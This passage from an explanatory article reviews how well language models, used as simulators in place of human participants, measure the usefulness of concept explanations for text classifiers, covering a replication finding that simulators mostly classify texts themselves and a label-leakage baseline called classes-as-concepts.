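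They also compared the ranking with eleven automatic measures. Methods that ranked higher tended to be more faithful (for example, they reproduced the classifier's outputs more accurately) and less complex (for example, they used fewer concepts at a time). In Colin and colleagues' study, by contrast, the heatmaps with the best faithfulness scores often weren't the most helpful to people. The difference could come from the explanations, the measures or the use of language models, and these experiments can't separate those causes.

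Most importantly for the method, Poché and colleagues detected no benefit from explanations when the prompt contained the real class names. When they replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", explanations clearly raised the score. Local explanations added nothing once the prompt included a global one. The researchers suspected that GPT-4o-mini was taking a shortcut by classifying the texts itself, which it could not do directly without the names.

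### Classifying the text instead of predicting the classifier

In September 2026, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reported a replication that supports this suspicion. Poché and Fanny Jourdan worked on both papers. The replication covered six datasets, with one public classifier for each, and used 50 random selections of texts instead of five. It used Qwen-3.5-9B as the main simulator and repeated the central comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4. The ranking was broadly the same as before. The sparse autoencoder came first, followed by ICA and a variant of NMF that allows negative activations, while PCA and SVD again ranked near the bottom.

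#### High scores without any information about the classifier

Some prompts contained only the task description and the class names, with no examples, outputs or explanations. Simulators still scored above 70% on several datasets, although the classifier misclassified about half of the texts.

Suppose there are 100 texts and the classifier labelled 50 correctly. A simulator that always gives the correct label will match those 50 outputs and none of the 50 errors, for a score of 50%. To reach 70%, it needs 20 more matches, and these can come only from the errors. It must therefore match at least 20 of the 50 errors, or 40%. If c is the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the simulator matches and e is the share of the errors,

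$$\frac{c + e}{2} = 0.7, \quad\text{so}\quad e = 1.4 - c \ge 0.4,$$

because c can't exceed 1. A simulator that matched only 90% of the correct outputs would have to match half of the errors.

These simulators had no information about the classifier, so simulator and classifier must often make the same mistakes independently. For example, a physician's biography that mostly describes operations could lead both to answer "surgeon". Wrong labels in the dataset, like those on ImageNet's kit foxes, could also explain some of the errors they appear to share. Balancing correct and incorrect outputs can't prevent a simulator from scoring well when its mistakes resemble the classifier's.

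On the IMDB film reviews, the simulators seemed to be judging each review's true label more than predicting the classifier's output. When the prompt gave only the class names, or the names and a global concept explanation, their answers matched the true labels more than 90% of the time. They matched the classifier's outputs only about half the time, whatever the prompt contained.

#### Small gains from explanations

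With real class names, concept explanations generally raised the scores of Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 by one to three points, and most of these gains were statistically significant. Word attributions, the text equivalent of heatmaps, significantly helped only Qwen, and written rationales did not reliably help any simulator. Every kind of explanation lowered the average score of Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the four.

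The explanations may have contained little that a simulator could use. Alternatively, the simulators may have relied mostly on what they had already learned about the task and changed few answers in response to the explanations, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* calls the shortcut hypothesis. Several results favour the shortcut hypothesis. For example, different prompts led to the same answer 77 to 90% of the time, even when one contained only class names and the other contained examples and explanations.

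Concept quality also made surprisingly little difference. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, the sparse autoencoder described the main concept for "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". SVD gave "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against "dentist". Qwen's average score was 71.2% with either method, although a person would surely find the sparse autoencoder's description more useful.

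The instructions do not seem to be at fault. Under the standard prompts, the simulator had to assign a class to each text, whereas Colin and colleagues told people to answer as the AI would. But scores generally fell when the replication used prompts that explicitly required the simulator to reproduce another classifier's answers, even where it would disagree.

Simulators can sometimes use explanations when the task is hard enough. The clearest gains came in a dataset of online comments labelled with emotions, where the choices included anger, annoyance and neutral, or admiration, approval and caring. These classes are hard to tell apart, and the simulators scored lower on them without explanations. The gains fit the shortcut hypothesis, since a model that can't easily classify the text has more to gain from information about the classifier.

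### How anonymous classes can reveal the answer

Replacing class names with "Class_0" and "Class_1" is meant to make a simulator learn from the examples and explanations, but the explanations can reveal what the labels mean. In the book example, an explanation that links Class_0 to "oven", "flour" and "bake" makes it obvious that Class_0 is cookery. The simulator can then classify the new books itself, as it did when the names were visible, without learning that the classifier mistakes cookbooks that mention vegetables for gardening books.

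Withholding explanations during evaluation does not prevent this form of label leakage, because the simulator only needs to learn each label's meaning once. The learning examples alone reveal these meanings less clearly, because the classifier misclassified about half of the examples.

To measure the problem, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* introduced a baseline called classes-as-concepts, in which the concepts are the class names. For example, the explanation of Class_0 would list the concept "cookery", which gives the simulator no information about how the classifier reaches its decisions.

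When the classes were anonymous, the classes-as-concepts baseline, which only decodes the labels, beat every real concept method. It raised Qwen's scores by 13.8 points over no explanation, compared with 11.6 points for the sparse autoencoder, the best real method. When the real names were visible, the baseline added only 0.2 points, as expected, because it repeated what the prompt already contained.

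The sparse autoencoder's concepts may have contained other useful information, but a gain of 11.6 points isn't evidence that they did, because decoding the labels alone can produce a larger gain. Replacing the class names in the explanations wouldn't solve this problem, since "teeth" identifies a dentist almost as well as "dentist" does.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* makes five recommendations for future experiments:

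- Include more of the classifier's errors.
- Add a baseline that reveals only the labels, such as classes-as-concepts.
- Use several simulators, report each one's results separately and prefer more capable models.
- Use enough random selections for stable estimates, and report the size of each effect along with its significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't easily solve from its training.

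The first recommendation needs some care when there are only two classes. If the classifier were wrong about 80% of the test texts, a simulator that always gave the true label would score 20%, but one that always gave the opposite label would score 80%. A simulator could notice from the learning examples that most outputs were wrong and reverse its answers, without learning which texts confuse the classifier.

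The last recommendation comes closest to removing the shortcut. Colin and colleagues' leaf task did this for people, because the botanical names were in effect anonymous labels to them, and a picture of leaf veins would not have revealed which name went with which family. A task with that property is much harder to find for a language model, which has learned from text on almost every subject.

### Stronger simulators

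The replication's simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step before answering. They were far less capable than the best language models of late 2026, and the replication paper warns that its findings may not apply to larger models. A more capable simulator might follow an instruction to imitate another classifier more reliably. It would also classify the texts better itself, which could make it more likely to take the shortcut.

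Tests of other kinds of explanation suggest that both effects are possible. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to predict how three smaller language models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini saw a model's answer to one question about a passage and predicted that model's answer to another. The table shows how much each kind of explanation of the first answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions.

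| Explanation of the first answer | Gain across the three models, in points |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| A justification the model wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential word or short phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 also gained the most from step-by-step reasoning, at 17.9 points. Stronger simulators can therefore change many of their answers when given an explanation.

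Most of that change had little to do with the particular model being explained. Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini the reasoning of one model, Llama-3-8B, and asked it to predict the other two models' answers. Its accuracy rose by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 20.3 points when it was given those models' own reasoning. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but not the Office of Eastern Medicine named in the question. This led GPT-5-mini to predict, correctly, that the model would give no answer. But this fact about the passage would have helped anyone trying to answer the question.

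Hong and Roth also trained small language models to imitate the question-answering models, with or without their explanations as extra training data. Of the explanation types, only step-by-step reasoning consistently improved the imitation. The benefits of highlighting an influential sentence did not reliably extend to the small models.

No similar test with concept explanations and a strong simulator appears to have been published. Such a test could easily include swapping explanations between models. Researchers could train two classifiers on the same texts and give the simulator the first classifier's concepts while it predicts the second's outputs. If these concepts raised its accuracy as much as the second classifier's own concepts did, the explanations would be helping with the task in general, or with behaviour that the two classifiers share.

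### Do simulators agree with people?

Even if a simulator uses explanations properly, the explanations that help it might differ from those that help people. ConSim's case for using language models rests largely on *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), which repeated a human study by Celar and Byrne with seven language models in place of the participants.

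In that study, an app judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, which is a familiar problem, or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. Some participants saw causal explanations of its decisions, and others saw counterfactual ones, which described what would have changed the result. Both groups rated how helpful the explanations were in 16 cases, then predicted the app's output in 16 new cases without explanations and rated their confidence. Celar and Byrne tested the effects of familiarity, explanation type and their interaction on each of the three measures, which gave nine statistical results.

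The two best language models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o Mini, each reproduced six of the nine results. Qwen reproduced all three results for prediction, the task most relevant here, and did worst on confidence. Its accuracy differed from people's, especially for the chemicals, so it reproduced comparisons between conditions better than scores.

This result is weak support for replacing people with language models. If a model had a 50% chance of matching each result, it would match six or more of the nine about a quarter of the time. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues tried seven models, so at least one could have done this by chance. The actual probability is hard to determine because the nine results are not independent and a match also depended on the direction of the difference. The researchers point out that the original study may have been in the models' training data. Their experiment also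 covered only one human study, which did not include concept explanations.

A direct comparison from January 2026 gives less support for using language models in place of people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people and two language models to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to altered versions of a question. With GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Across explanations from GPT-4 and two other models, accuracy rose by about 30 points for the weaker predicting model and about 15 for the stronger one.

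The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. People had to answer every question, but the simulators could apparently decline. On one type of question, the weaker simulator scored 40.5% without explanations, below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that declining counted as an error. Part of its gain may therefore have come from answering more often. People's two-point gain, on 700 questions, could also easily be due to chance.

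Comparing individual answers is a better test of agreement between people and simulators. A simulator gave the same answer as a person 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, while random guessing would produce 50% agreement. The explanations raised people's average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale but hardly changed their accuracy.

No comparison of this kind exists for concept explanations. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no actual proof that the ranking would be similar" with people. The human studies of CRAFT and ACE can't substitute for one, because they used images and did not include ICA, PCA, SVD or sparse autoencoders.

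In a human study, detecting a gain as small as two points with 80% probability would take roughly 400 to 800 people per group, if scores varied as much as in Colin and colleagues' husky and leaf experiments. Detecting the gains of more than ten points with anonymous classes would take only about 30 people per group, but label leakage could explain those gains. The study would therefore need a group that sees classes-as-concepts, alongside groups that see real concepts or no explanation.
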